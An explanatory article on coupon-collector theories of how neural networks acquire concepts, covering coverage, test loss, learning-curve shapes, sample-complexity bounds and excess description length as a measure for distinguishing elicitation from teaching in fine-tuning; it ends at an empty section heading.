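# Theoretical models of how neural networks acquire concepts from training data

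## What it means for a network to acquire a concept

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into probabilities for the possible answers. During training, a program gives the network examples that each pair an input with its correct output. After every example or small batch, it adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct output more probable. Because the network's abilities come from this process rather than being written in by hand, a basic theoretical question is how much data a network needs to acquire a given ability. One family of theories treats learning as collecting. Each example is a random draw that shows the network a separate item, and the network learns an item once that item has appeared often enough. The simplest of these theories is the coupon-collector model, named after the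 problem of working out how many packets, each containing one random coupon, someone must buy to collect the full set.

Suppose a network must learn the birthplaces of 1,000 invented people. Each person comes from one of 16 towns, and no pattern links the names to the towns. Each training example is a sentence about one of these people, worded in one of many possible ways. A *concept* is a separately learnable unit of a task, such as a fact, a rule or a skill. Here each person's birthplace is a concept, so the number of concepts, K, is 1,000. A *draw* is one randomly sampled training example, and n is the number of draws. Each draw shows one concept, though in richer models it can show several. The *concept weight* p_k is the probability that a draw shows concept k. If all the people are equally common in the training data, every weight is 1/1,000.

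Two further terms describe what has happened so far in training. An *exposure* is one occurrence of a given concept, and m stands for the number of exposures that the network needs to learn it. *Coverage* is the fraction of all K concepts that have appeared at least once. If the first five sentences concern Anna, Ben, Anna, Carla and Anna, then n is 5, Anna's birthplace has had three exposures, and coverage is 3 in 1,000. Coverage describes the data alone, so a concept counts towards it whether or not the network has learned anything from seeing it. (The word has other technical uses: in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) it refers to how a trained model's probabilities compare with those of the data.)

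### Test loss and the learning curve

The usual score for a single answer is the cross-entropy loss, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output. If the network assigns each of the 16 towns a probability of 1/16, the loss is 4 bits, using a base-2 logarithm. If it assigns nearly all the probability to the correct town, the loss is close to zero. *Test loss* is the average of this score over fresh examples from the same source as the training data. In the birthplace task, a fresh example can be a new sentence about a familiar person, so low test loss means that the network has retained many of the facts. It cannot mean that the network infers the birthplaces of unfamiliar people, because there is no pattern from which to infer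 them.

A *learning curve* plots test loss or error rate against the number of training examples. The standard definition, given in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), sets the curve's value at n to the expected loss on new data, averaged over random training sets of size n. The average is needed because a single set of 1,000 sentences may happen to repeat some people and omit others. The *sample complexity* of a given level of loss or error is the number of examples at which the curve reaches that level.

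Much of the neural-network literature also uses "learning curve" for a plot of loss against training steps, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. During a single pass through the data, the number of steps and the number of examples, n, increase together. When the network makes several passes over a fixed set, the number of steps keeps increasing while n stays the same. According to Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, more examples reduce ignorance of the environment, while more steps on the same examples only reduce the incompleteness of a computation. A claim that learning is "exponential" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies what the horizontal axis measures.

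### Seeing most concepts, scoring well and having them all

The share of concepts seen, the test loss, and success on a task that needs every concept are easy to confuse. Donoway and colleagues use a small model in which all concepts are equally common and the network learns each one from its first example. Applied to the 1,000 birthplaces, with a loss of 4 bits for an unlearned fact and zero for a learned one, the model gives these approximate values, averaged over many runs.

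| Draws (n) | Coverage | Test loss (bits) | Chance that all 1,000 facts have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.47 | practically 0 |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 0.20 | practically 0 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.027 | 0.1% |
| 7,000 | 99.9% | 0.004 | 40% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0002 | 96% |

After 5,000 draws, the test loss has fallen by more than 99%, and the network would look nearly perfect on an ordinary benchmark. But it is still missing about seven facts on average, so it will almost always fail to sort all 1,000 people by birthplace without a mistake, unless it guesses the missing facts correctly. By the coupon-collector formula, it takes about 7,500 draws on average to see every fact at least once.

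Even careful researchers can easily confuse one quantity with another. In their main text, Donoway and colleagues describe a task in which the model must see every concept before it can generalise. In their detailed calculation, however, the test loss falls a little with each new concept, long before the set is complete. These are different tasks, so a prediction about one may not hold for the other.

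Test loss falls in proportion to coverage only when all people have equal weight. If 100 of the 1,000 people account for 90% of all sentences, in equal parts, and the network has learned only those 100, coverage may be as low as 10%, but the test loss has dropped by 90%, from 4 bits to 0.4. Donoway and colleagues state the general rule that a concept that lowers the loss by Δ on a share π of the inputs lowers the average loss by π × Δ. In this example, learning the birthplace of a frequently mentioned person lowers the test loss by 0.036 bits, and learning that of a rarely mentioned person lowers it by about 0.0004, a ratio of 81 to 1.

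When learning is immediate, test loss tracks the *missing mass*, the probability that the next example shows a concept not yet seen. Novikov bases his whole theory on the complement of the missing mass, the "learning level", which he defines as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered and not forgotten. He derives the learning curve from that definition instead of assuming its shape.

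### Three shapes of curve

An exponential curve has the form e^(−cn), where n is the number of examples and c is a constant. Adding a fixed number of examples always removes the same fraction of the remaining loss. The birthplace task with equal weights has an exponential curve, and its loss halves about every 693 draws.

A power law has the form n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and the exponent β sets how steeply the loss falls. Each halving of the loss multiplies the data required by the same factor. That factor is 4 when β = 0.5 and 1,024 when β = 0.1, so with a small exponent the loss keeps falling, but further improvement takes very large amounts of data.

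An S-shaped curve hardly moves at first, then drops quickly and levels off. Novikov derives one, the logistic curve, by assuming that the chance of mastering a new item grows with the share already mastered. He also warns that scoring can produce an S-shaped curve if it applies a pass-or-fail threshold to a smooth exponential. The last column of the table shows a similar effect. The rate of complete success rises from almost zero at 5,000 draws to 96% at 10,000, although nothing abrupt happens inside the network and the test loss declines at a steady proportional rate throughout.

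On ordinary axes, an exponential and a power law both appear to fall steeply and then flatten, so readers cannot reliably tell them apart by eye. Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, make the difference visible.

| Loss curve | Ordinary axes | Logarithmic loss, ordinary n | Both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Steep from the start, then flat | Straight line | Nearly flat, then an ever steeper plunge |
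| Power law | Steep from the start, then a long tail | A curve that keeps flattening | Straight line with slope −β |
| S-shaped (logistic) | Flat, then a drop, then flat | Flat, then a straight line | Flat, then an ever steeper plunge |

An exponential and an S-shaped curve look much alike when both axes are logarithmic. They are easier to tell apart on ordinary axes, where the exponential falls fastest at the first examples and the S-shaped curve falls fastest somewhere in the middle. Loss that no amount of data can remove, for instance because some answers are truly random, can also make a curve's shape misleading, because it bends every straight line in the table towards the horizontal. Viering and Loog therefore advise fitting curves with a non-zero final error in most cases. Their review of the evidence found no single formula that describes all learning curves.

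### The other meaning of "concept"

Classical learning theory uses "concept" for something much larger, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) uses this definition and calls a set of such functions a concept class. The usage goes back decades. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* (Haussler, Opper and colleagues) studies a learner that tries to infer an unknown "target concept" that belongs to a known class.

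In the birthplace task, the inputs would be the 16,000 statements that pair a person with a town, and a concept would label each statement true or false. The complete answer key is then a single concept, whereas under a collecting theory it would be 1,000 concepts. There are 16 to the power of 1,000 possible answer keys, and learning means finding the correct one, or one that is wrong on few inputs.

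Theorems about the classical kind of concept are also relevant to the collecting kind. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) proves that when the class includes rules that fit the data essentially without error, the best achievable learning curve has one of three rates: exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Without this condition, Hanneke and Moran find four rates, with the exponential one guaranteed for every finite class. The set of answer keys in the birthplace task is finite, so an exponential rate is achievable whatever the weights, but its constants depend on the weights. If some people appear once in a billion sentences, the exponential stage may begin only after billions of draws, and the curve before then can look like a power law. The finite number of concepts therefore doesn't determine which shape an experiment will show.

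### Four assumptions

The simplest coupon-collector model assumes that concepts have equal weights, draws are independent, the network learns each concept the first time it is drawn, and concepts are separate and permanent. Donoway and colleagues make all four assumptions in their calculation. They call their toy models conceptual illustrations, with functional forms chosen to keep the algebra tractable. Novikov's basic model makes the last three assumptions but allows unequal weights.

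The assumption that most obviously fails for natural text is equal weights, since a capital city is mentioned far more often than a village. Unequal weights can change the shape of the learning curve as well as the speed of learning. In Novikov's model, the same learner has an exponential curve under equal weights and a power-law curve under a Zipf distribution, in which a concept's weight falls as a power of its rank. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) also relates the shape of the curve to item frequencies in a toy model.

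Independence means that the next example shows concept k with probability p_k, regardless of the earlier examples. A training set that listed each person exactly once would violate independence and reach full coverage after 1,000 examples, whereas random draws need about 7,500. A run of sentences about the same person also violates independence, but it slows coverage because it repeats a concept that has already appeared.

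Learning at first sight sets m to 1, which assumes both that a network must see an unrelated fact at least once and that one exposure is enough. The first claim is hard to dispute. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that a network cannot meaningfully distinguish one absent token (a piece of text that a language model predicts) from another, and that this sets a minimum data requirement for every model, optimiser and loss function. The second claim is much stronger, given that each training step moves the parameters only slightly. Novikov's more general model allows each exposure to succeed with some probability w. Without forgetting, and with equal weights, a w of 0.1 makes learning about ten times slower but leaves the curve exponential.

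A network does not acquire a concept permanently if later training can erase it. When Novikov adds a probability u of forgetting, the learning level settles at w/(w + u) however long training lasts. With w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, a tenth of the material is always missing.

Separateness requires that learning one concept neither helps nor harms the learning of any other. Novikov lists this assumption among the limits of his model, which does not represent transfer of skill, interference or generalisation. The invented birthplaces are designed so that learning one does not help with another, though it might still do harm. If they were replaced with 1,000 sums, such as 37 + 45, a network that learned the rule of addition from the first 50 could answer the other 950 without having seen them. Coverage would be only 5% when the network had mastered the task, and there would arguably have been only one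 concept to learn.

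## The equal-weight account: a concept is learned when first seen

Under the four assumptions of the simplest coupon-collector model, the only free parameters are K and the loss on an unlearned concept, and together they determine the rest of the learning curve. *The Careless Coupon Collector's Problem* (Cruciani and Dudeja, 2026) traces the mathematics to a puzzle that Abraham de Moivre posed in 1708.

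### How the test loss falls

Any one draw misses a given concept, such as Anna's birthplace, with probability 1 − 1/K. Since the draws are independent, the first n draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^n. The same holds for every other concept, so the expected number of concepts seen is

K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n), or about K(1 − e^(−n/K)).

The approximation works because ln(1 − 1/K) is very close to −1/K when K is large. An example about Anna cannot also be about Ben, so seeing one concept is not independent of seeing another. This does not affect the result, because expected values add even when events are dependent.

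Let Δ be the loss that the network saves on an example once it has learned the relevant concept. In the birthplace task, Δ is 4 bits. A fresh test example shows a still unseen concept with average probability (1 − 1/K)^n. The excess test loss, meaning the loss above the level that the network would reach with every concept learned, is therefore

Δ(1 − 1/K)^n, or about Δe^(−n/K).

With K = 1,000, these formulas give the earlier coverage and loss figures for the birthplace task, such as 632 concepts seen after 1,000 draws. Individual training runs stay close to these averages (the standard deviation after 1,000 draws is about 10 concepts), so a single run traces the loss curve fairly well.

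Each halving of the loss takes K × ln 2 draws, which gives the figure of 693 for the birthplace task. After ten halvings, or about 6,930 draws, the loss is 0.004 bits. The next halving takes as many draws as the first but reduces the loss by only a thousandth as much.

The approximate formula depends on the number of draws, n, and the number of concepts, K, only through the ratio n/K. Doubling the number of concepts should therefore stretch the loss curve to twice its length without otherwise changing its shape. Cutting the loss to 1% of its starting value takes about 4.6 draws per concept, whether there are a thousand concepts or a million. This prediction is easy to test because it has no adjustable constants.

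### The wait for the last concept

Collecting every concept follows a different rule. Once the network has seen i concepts, the next draw shows a new one with probability (K − i)/K, so the average wait for a new concept is K/(K − i) draws. The wait is a single draw at the start and K draws when only one concept is missing. Adding up the waits gives the expected total:

K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) = K × H_K.

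H_K is the K-th harmonic number, which is close to ln K + 0.577 for large K. The expected total is therefore about K ln K + 0.58K, or 7,485 draws for 1,000 concepts. The last 100 concepts take most of these draws, about 5,200, while the first 500 take about 693 and the next 400 take about 1,600. The last concept alone takes 1,000 draws on average.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of concepts from 1,000 to 2,000 more than doubles the number of draws needed to learn them all, from 7,485 to about 16,400. Learning every concept takes 7.5 draws per concept when there are 1,000 concepts and 14.4 when there are a million, while cutting the loss to 1% takes 4.6 draws per concept in both cases.

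The finishing time also varies far more between runs than the loss does. The waits are independent of one another, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total comes to about 1.28K, or 1,279 draws for 1,000 concepts. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, in *On a Classical Problem of Probability Theory* (1961), gave the full distribution for large K. If T is the draw that completes the collection and c is any fixed number, then

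P(T ≤ K ln K + cK) → exp(−e^(−c)) as K grows.

This is a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the late side than on the early side. With 1,000 concepts, half of all runs finish within about 7,270 draws, 5% finish within about 5,800, and 5% take more than about 9,870.

The spread stays proportional to K as K grows. Cruciani and Dudeja state in passing that, for any positive c, the chance of exceeding the average by more than cK draws vanishes as K grows. The limit law contradicts this for fixed c. For example, the chance of exceeding the average by more than K draws approaches about 19%.

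### A sudden rise in success while the loss falls smoothly

Sorting all 1,000 people by birthplace without an error requires every concept. After n draws, the expected number of missing concepts is about Ke^(−n/K). When each concept is unlikely to be missing, the number missing closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. A Poisson count is zero with probability e^(−mean), so the chance of success is about

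exp(−Ke^(−n/K)).

This restates the limit law in terms of n. With 1,000 concepts, the success rate is about 8% after 6,000 draws, 72% after 8,000 and 88% after 9,000. It climbs from 5% to 95% between 5,800 and 9,870 draws, while the test loss falls from about 0.012 bits to 0.0002. Both losses look like zero on a chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 4 bits, so the success rate climbs when the loss already appears to have reached zero.

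The apparent jump comes from the choice of score, which intermediate cases make clearer. If a task requires r particular concepts out of the 1,000, the network has learned all of them with probability about (1 − e^(−n/K))^r, which gives these approximate figures.

| Concepts the task requires (r) | Draws for 10% success | Draws for 50% success | Draws for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 700 | 2,300 |
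| 10 | 1,600 | 2,700 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 3,800 | 5,000 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 6,100 | 7,300 | 9,200 |

In every row, success takes between 2,200 and 3,100 draws to rise from 10% to 90%, so it does not rise any faster in absolute terms on the larger tasks. The rise looks abrupt on those tasks because it starts later, after a long stretch at zero. Reaching 90% takes more than 20 times as many draws as reaching 10% when the task requires one concept, but only 1.5 times as many when it requires all 1,000.

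The curve becomes steeper relative to its position as K grows, but slowly. The rise from 5% to 95% takes about 4K draws and is centred near K ln K. For 1,000 concepts, reaching 95% takes about 1.7 times as much data as reaching 5%. For a million concepts, it still takes about 1.3 times as much.

How many examples a learner needs can also depend on which answers are allowed. Bab Hadiashar, Nayak and Sinha (2023) describe an example from classical learning theory in *Optimal lower bounds for Quantum Learning via Information Theory*. An unknown set contains all but one of N items, and the learner must produce a rule for membership that errs on at most 1 in N test examples. If the rule has to exclude exactly one item, the learner needs on the order of N ln N examples, because it may have to see all the other items to identify the absent one. If any rule is allowed, on the order of N examples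 are enough, because a learner that has not seen the absent item can answer that all N items belong to the set. That answer is false, but it causes an error only when the absent item comes up in a test, and an item that has not appeared in so many draws is probably rare.

### When a concept needs several exposures

A network may need m exposures to learn a concept instead of one. In the simplest extension of the model, the network learns nothing from the first m − 1 exposures and everything from exposure number m. Let x = n/K be the average number of exposures per concept so far. The share of concepts that remain unlearned is then about

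S_m(x) = e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^(m−1)/(m−1)!).

With m = 2, this equals (1 + x)e^(−x). After 1,000 draws, 74% of the original loss remains, compared with 37% when one exposure is enough. The curve is flat at the start, because almost no concept has appeared twice, and it falls fastest when x is 1. A fixed threshold of two or more exposures therefore turns the exponential curve into an S-shaped one, even though the concepts have equal weights.

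Donald Newman and Lawrence Shepp worked out the time needed to complete m full collections in *The Double Dixie Cup Problem* (1960). For a fixed m, the expected number of draws is

K ln K + (m − 1) K ln ln K + O(K).

The term O(K) is a remainder that grows no faster than a constant times K, where the constant depends on m. According to the formula, the first exposure requires K ln K draws, and each further one adds only K ln ln K, which is much smaller when K is enormous.

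The saving holds even for moderate K, because most concepts have already appeared more than once when the last one first appears. With 1,000 concepts, the average concept has appeared 7.5 times at that point, and only seven or eight have appeared just once. Seeing every concept at least twice therefore takes about 9,900 draws, only 32% more than seeing each at least once.

However, the formula is much less reliable as a numerical estimate. The expected number of draws is exactly K times the integral of 1 − (1 − S_m(t))^K over t from zero to infinity. The table compares this exact value for K = 1,000 with the value of the formula without its unknown O(K) remainder.

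| Exposures needed (m) | Expected draws | K ln K + (m − 1) K ln ln K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 8,800 |
| 5 | 15,500 | 14,600 |
| 10 | 23,500 | 24,300 |
| 100 | 136,000 | 198,000 |

The close match at m = 10 is a coincidence. Erdős and Rényi's results also give the constant in the remainder, which is 0.577 − ln((m − 1)!). For m = 10, including this constant lowers the estimate from 24,300 to about 12,100, roughly half the true value, even though it should make the estimate more accurate.

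The approximation is useful only when ln K is large compared with (m − 1) ln ln K. For m = 2, the formula is about 10% too low at a thousand concepts and 5% too low at a million, which is good enough for rough planning. For m = 10, the number of draws it adds for the nine extra exposures exceeds K ln K until K passes about 3 × 10^13. For m = 100, K would have to pass about 10^278, far more concepts than any training set could contain. When m is much larger than ln K, a better first guess is m × K, because the numbers of exposures even out across concepts. With m = 100 and K = 1,000, this guess gives 100,000 draws, while the true figure is 136,000.

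Theorists who need only a guarantee often avoid these difficulties by assuming more data than necessary. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies a type of network used to generate images, includes a proof that requires at least two samples from each of K equally common clusters. To make the chance of failure negligible, the proof uses (1 + ln d) × K ln K samples, where d is the number of dimensions of the data. For 1,000 clusters in 100 dimensions, this comes to about 38,700 samples, nearly four times the expected requirement.

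### A baseline and a floor

No large body of natural text satisfies all the assumptions, but the model's exact predictions are a useful baseline for judging whether a network learns slowly or quickly for the number of concepts involved. If the measured loss falls more slowly than e^(−n/K), the network may need several exposures to each concept, it may be forgetting, or examples of the same concept may come in clusters. A faster fall suggests that the network is inferring some concepts from others, or that a few common concepts dominate the test.

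The model also sets a minimum amount of training data for any learner that cannot infer an unseen concept, regardless of the network's size or the training method. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The proof constructs a set of inputs, each with a correct final answer that depends on a separate coin flip. If an input is missing from the training sample, the sample contains no information about that input's coin flip, so no calculation on the sample can do better than guessing for that input, even if every training example includes the intermediate steps that lead to its answer.

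A learner may also be unaware that a concept exists. *Structural Decoupling* (2025) considers a problem that divides into w equally likely regions. If the sample contains nothing from one of them, the data look the same as if that region did not exist or were part of another. Identifying all the regions therefore takes on the order of w ln w samples in the worst case. The paper adds to this the examples needed to learn what happens inside each region. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* applies the same kind of bound to the set of tokens that can follow a piece of text.

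These arguments are relevant to natural data even though they use equal weights, because equal weights are the most favourable case for seeing everything. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a short proof that no other weights are more favourable. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers use to break a network's internal activity into components, and examines how many inputs it takes before every component has received one.

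The proof begins with the expected number of unseen items, which is the sum of (1 − p_k)^n over all k. Because (1 − p)^n is convex (its graph curves upwards), moving weight from a rare item to a common one raises the rare item's term by more than it lowers the common item's. The sum is therefore smallest when all the weights are equal.

An expected value alone does not settle how often the collection is incomplete, because the missing items could in principle all fall in a few unlucky runs. The proof rules this out by comparing pairs of items. Draws that miss one item are more likely to show another, so two items are absent together no more often than they would be if their absences were independent. It follows that, if E is the expected number of missing items, at least one is missing with probability E/(1 + E) or more. To see all K items with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable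 chance of failure, a learner therefore needs

n ≥ (K − 1) × ln(K(1 − δ)/δ).

For 1,000 concepts and a 5% chance of failure, the lower bound is 9,842 draws, whatever the weights. Equal weights require about 9,870, so the bound could be raised by only about 28 draws.

This floor applies to coverage, not to test loss. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 people account for 90% of the sentences, in equal parts. If the other 900 people share the remaining 10% equally, the network has seen only about 19% of the facts after 1,000 draws, compared with 63% under equal weights. But its loss has dropped to 9% of the starting value, compared with 37%, because it has seen the facts for nearly all the people who make up most of the test. After 10,000 draws, the loss is higher under the unequal weights, at about 3% of its starting value, compared with less than 0.01% under equal weights.

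The floor also disappears when concepts share a pattern, as sums do, or when the network already learned the facts in earlier training. Donoway and colleagues apply the model to fine-tuning that teaches a network something new, where collecting is harder to avoid.

### The model at work inside a proof

Theoretical papers often use the coupon-collector calculation as one step in a larger argument. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) uses it to show that a model can need far less training data when its input includes helpful reference material, even if the model is never trained to reproduce that material.

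Their task is an invented chain of translations that uses d phrasebooks. Each phrasebook has A² rules, one for every pair of characters in an alphabet of A characters. At each level, the text shifts by one character and the phrasebook converts each pair into a pair from the next alphabet. The learner sees the original text and the final translation but not the stages between them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without help from the phrasebooks, a broad class of learning methods, including standard gradient-based training, needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with d.

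With help, the learner can learn one rule at a time. In the simplest version of the proof, an algorithm gives a simplified model every rule except one. It tries each of the A² possible translations for the missing rule until the final output is correct, stores the successful candidate, and moves on to another rule. Every translation step is reversible, so a wrong candidate always produces a wrong output as long as the text uses the missing rule. If the relevant pair of characters never appears at that level, all the candidates give the same output and the algorithm cannot tell them apart, so the text must use all d × A² rules at least once.

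Zhu and colleagues generate the text at random, so all A² pairs are equally likely at the start. They prove that shifting and translating such a text leaves its pairs independent and equally likely, so each level is a separate coupon-collector problem with K = A² items. By a standard bound, K ln(K/δ) draws are enough to see all K items with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because each item is missing after n draws with probability at most e^(−n/K), and the chance that at least one item is missing is at most K times as large. For 1,000 items and a 5% chance of failure, the bound gives 9,903 draws, just above the true requirement of about 9,870.

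To cover all d levels at once, Zhu and colleagues allow each level a failure chance of δ/d. They conclude that a random text of 2A² ln(Ad/δ) pairs uses every rule with probability at least 1 − δ. For five phrasebooks and an alphabet of ten characters, about 1,400 pairs are enough to use all 500 rules with 95% probability. The search then requires at most about A⁴ × d passes through that text. Measured by the total length of text processed, counting repetitions, the training data required is of order A⁶ × d log d, which for a fixed alphabet grows only slightly faster than the number of phrasebooks.

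Two of the assumptions that are doubtful for natural text hold in this proof, because Zhu and colleagues generate draws that are independent and equally likely and prove that each translation preserves both properties. They also do not assume that the model learns a rule when it first appears. The coupon-collector step guarantees only that the text contains the evidence for every rule, and the model learns the rules through the search. In a version for two phrasebooks, they replace the search with gradient descent, the method of small parameter adjustments used to train real networks, and prove that one or two updates per rule are enough. They leave the corresponding result for longer chains as a conjecture.

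## What each example adds: the coupon-collector model of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained network to a particular task, usually with far less data than the original training used. When a fine-tuned network passes a test it used to fail, the fine-tuning may have brought out an ability the network already had, which Donoway and colleagues call *elicitation*, or created a new one, which they call *teaching*. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous ability that is already present, whereas teaching it from scratch takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Ordinary test scores are not enough to tell elicitation from teaching, because a network with a hidden ability and a network without it can perform equally badly before fine-tuning, and both can improve as the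 number of examples grows.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring, in bits, how much a network learns from its examples. They use the coupon-collector model to predict how this measure should behave when a network has to learn new concepts one at a time.

### Scoring each example before training on it

The measure is *excess description length*, or EDL. For each training example, the network first predicts the answer, the program records the loss ℓ, and only then does the program adjust the parameters. After n examples, the recorded losses add up to the cost of meeting all the examples for the first time. Training may then continue with further passes over the same data. When it ends, the experimenter measures the final test loss, L_test, and calculates

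EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n × L_test.

The unit is bits because a loss is also the length of a message. Suppose a sender has all the questions and answers, a receiver has only the questions, and both have identical copies of the untrained network. The sender encodes each answer using the network's current predictions, so the better the network predicts an answer, the fewer bits it takes. Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical. The sum of the losses is the length of the whole message, and n × L_test is the length of a message about n fresh examples if both sides start with the trained network. EDL is the first length minus the second, which Donoway and colleagues interpret as the predictive information the network has absorbed.

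If the first five sentences in the birthplace task concern Anna, Ben, Anna, Carla and Anna, the facts about the three new people take 4 bits each to encode, or 12 in total. The network still lacks 997 of the 1,000 facts, so five fresh examples would take 19.9 bits on average, and EDL is 12 − 19.9 = −7.9 bits. EDL is negative here because the sample happens to include two repeats, which is rare in five draws from 1,000 people. Over many samples of five sentences, EDL averages about +0.06 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average cannot be negative if no training step increases the expected test loss. They advise researchers to report the spread as well, especially for small datasets.

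If every answer in training and testing were a fresh coin flip, the training data would not help with the test, and EDL would average zero however much the network memorised. The birthplaces are also arbitrary, but the same people reappear in the test with the same towns, so EDL counts every fact the network retains. A network can therefore have a high EDL through rote learning alone. Donoway and colleagues accept this and describe EDL as a measure of prediction, regardless of how the network achieves it.

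### The formula for collected concepts

The coupon-collector version still assumes that weights are equal and that the model learns each concept the first time it appears. As before, Δ is the loss that learning a concept removes. Any loss that remains after learning appears in both halves of the EDL formula and cancels, so we can ignore it.

Each concept costs Δ the first time it appears and nothing afterwards. The summed loss is therefore Δ times the number of different concepts seen, which the coverage formula puts at KΔ(1 − e^(−u)) on average, where u = n/K is the number of draws per concept. The final test loss is Δe^(−u), so n fresh examples would cost nΔe^(−u), which equals KΔue^(−u). Subtracting gives

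EDL = KΔ[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

The expression in square brackets is also the expected share of concepts that have appeared at least twice. The summed loss includes every concept seen so far, and the subtracted term nearly equals Δ times the expected number of concepts seen exactly once. Average EDL therefore grows like a coupon collection in which each coupon counts only after a second copy has been drawn. It follows the same S-shaped curve as a network that needs two exposures to learn each concept, although this network needs only one.

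When n is much smaller than K, repeats are rare and EDL is about Δn²/(2K), so doubling the data quadruples it. When n is much larger than K, EDL levels off at KΔ, the information in the complete answer key (4,000 bits for the birthplaces). EDL per example, EDL/n, rises at first as nΔ/(2K) and later falls as KΔ/n. It peaks at about 0.298Δ, where e^u = 1 + u + u², or u ≈ 1.79.

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 birthplaces, with rounded averages in bits.

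| Draws (n) | Coverage | Summed first-sight loss | n × final test loss | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 381 | 362 | 19 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 39.3% | 1,574 | 1,213 | 361 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2,528 | 1,472 | 1,057 | 1.06 |
| 1,790 | 83.3% | 3,332 | 1,195 | 2,137 | 1.19 |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 3,801 | 597 | 3,203 | 1.07 |
| 6,908 | 99.9% | 3,996 | 28 | 3,968 | 0.57 |

After 100 draws, EDL is a small difference between two large numbers. Its standard deviation between runs is about 9 bits, which is nearly half its average. At the peak, the standard deviation is only about 5% of the average, so the rising part of the curve is the hardest to measure.

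### Where the acceleration ends

In Donoway and colleagues' model, total EDL grows by Δue^(−u) per draw, which is largest at u = 1. For 1,000 concepts, EDL therefore stops accelerating after 1,000 draws, when coverage is 63%, and EDL per example peaks after 1,790 draws, at 83% coverage. This does not support their proposition that EDL accelerates as n approaches K ln K, the approximate number of draws that a full collection takes, and then saturates. K ln K is 6,908 draws here. By then the network has absorbed more than 99% of the information, and another draw adds only about a fiftieth of what a draw added at the fastest point. The paper does not make this comparison, but it follows from the paper's equation with a few lines of arithmetic.

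The mismatch grows with the number of concepts, because the peak stays at 1.79 draws per concept while ln K keeps increasing. For a million concepts, the peak comes at 1.79 million draws, while K ln K is 13.8 million. The two are equal only at about six concepts. The paper's appendix first places the peak around n = K, but its summary a few lines later correctly gives 1.79K.

The proposition would be roughly right for the all-or-nothing task in the paper's main text. Suppose every example has a loss of Δ until the last concept appears, at draw T, and the loss then drops to zero. EDL is zero before T and TΔ afterwards. Averaged over many runs with K = 1,000 concepts, total EDL would grow fastest at about 7,100 draws, close to K ln K, and level off at about 30,000 bits instead of 4,000. EDL per example would peak at about 9,400 draws. If each new concept instead lowers the loss a little, an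 experimenter who looks for the peak near K ln K will look several times too far along the curve.

### Why EDL per example rises at first

Almost any gradual improvement makes EDL per example rise, though Donoway and colleagues treat a stage of rising EDL per example as a sign of teaching and offer the coupon-collector model to explain it. For a network that makes a single pass through the data, EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the current loss. The two losses are equal at the start. If the loss then falls by s bits with each example, after n examples the current loss is sn bits below its starting value, while the average is only about sn/2 bits below it. EDL per example is therefore about sn/2 bits, which increases with n.

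This argument does not refer to concepts. The coupon-collector model is the special case in which s equals Δ/K. The argument does need a finite initial slope, which a pure power law lacks. Extra passes over the data change little, because EDL per example cannot exceed the total fall in test loss unless the early predictions are worse than the untrained network's. So if a handful of examples barely improves the final network, EDL per example must start near zero.

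Another toy model in the same paper gives a hump of this kind without any collecting. It concerns tasks in which a network must learn both a format, such as beginning each reply with "The answer is", and the capability itself. Donoway and colleagues assume for simplicity that each part of the loss falls in a straight line until the network has learned that part. With one part alone, EDL per example climbs to half the initial loss, reaches its peak when learning is complete, and then falls in proportion to 1/n. (Their simplified formula for the climb is twice too large, because it leaves out the fall in loss during the pass.)

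When the network has to learn both a format and a capability, the curve can have two humps. Suppose the format accounts for 2 bits, which the network learns over the first 50 examples, and the capability for 4 bits, which it learns over 5,000. EDL per example rises to about 1 bit at 50 examples, falls to about 0.3 near 350, and rises again to about 2 at 5,000. An experiment whose smallest dataset had 100 examples would miss the first rise and show a decline followed by an increase. If it also stopped at 300 examples, it would show only the decline, and a researcher could mistake teaching a new capability for elicitation. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

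The height of the peak is somewhat more informative than the rise. It is about 30% of the initial excess loss in the coupon-collector model and 50% when the loss falls in a straight line. But in single-pass training, the learning curve fully determines average EDL, so average EDL cannot distinguish the coupon-collector model from any other mechanism that produces the same exponential decline in loss.

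### When one example is enough

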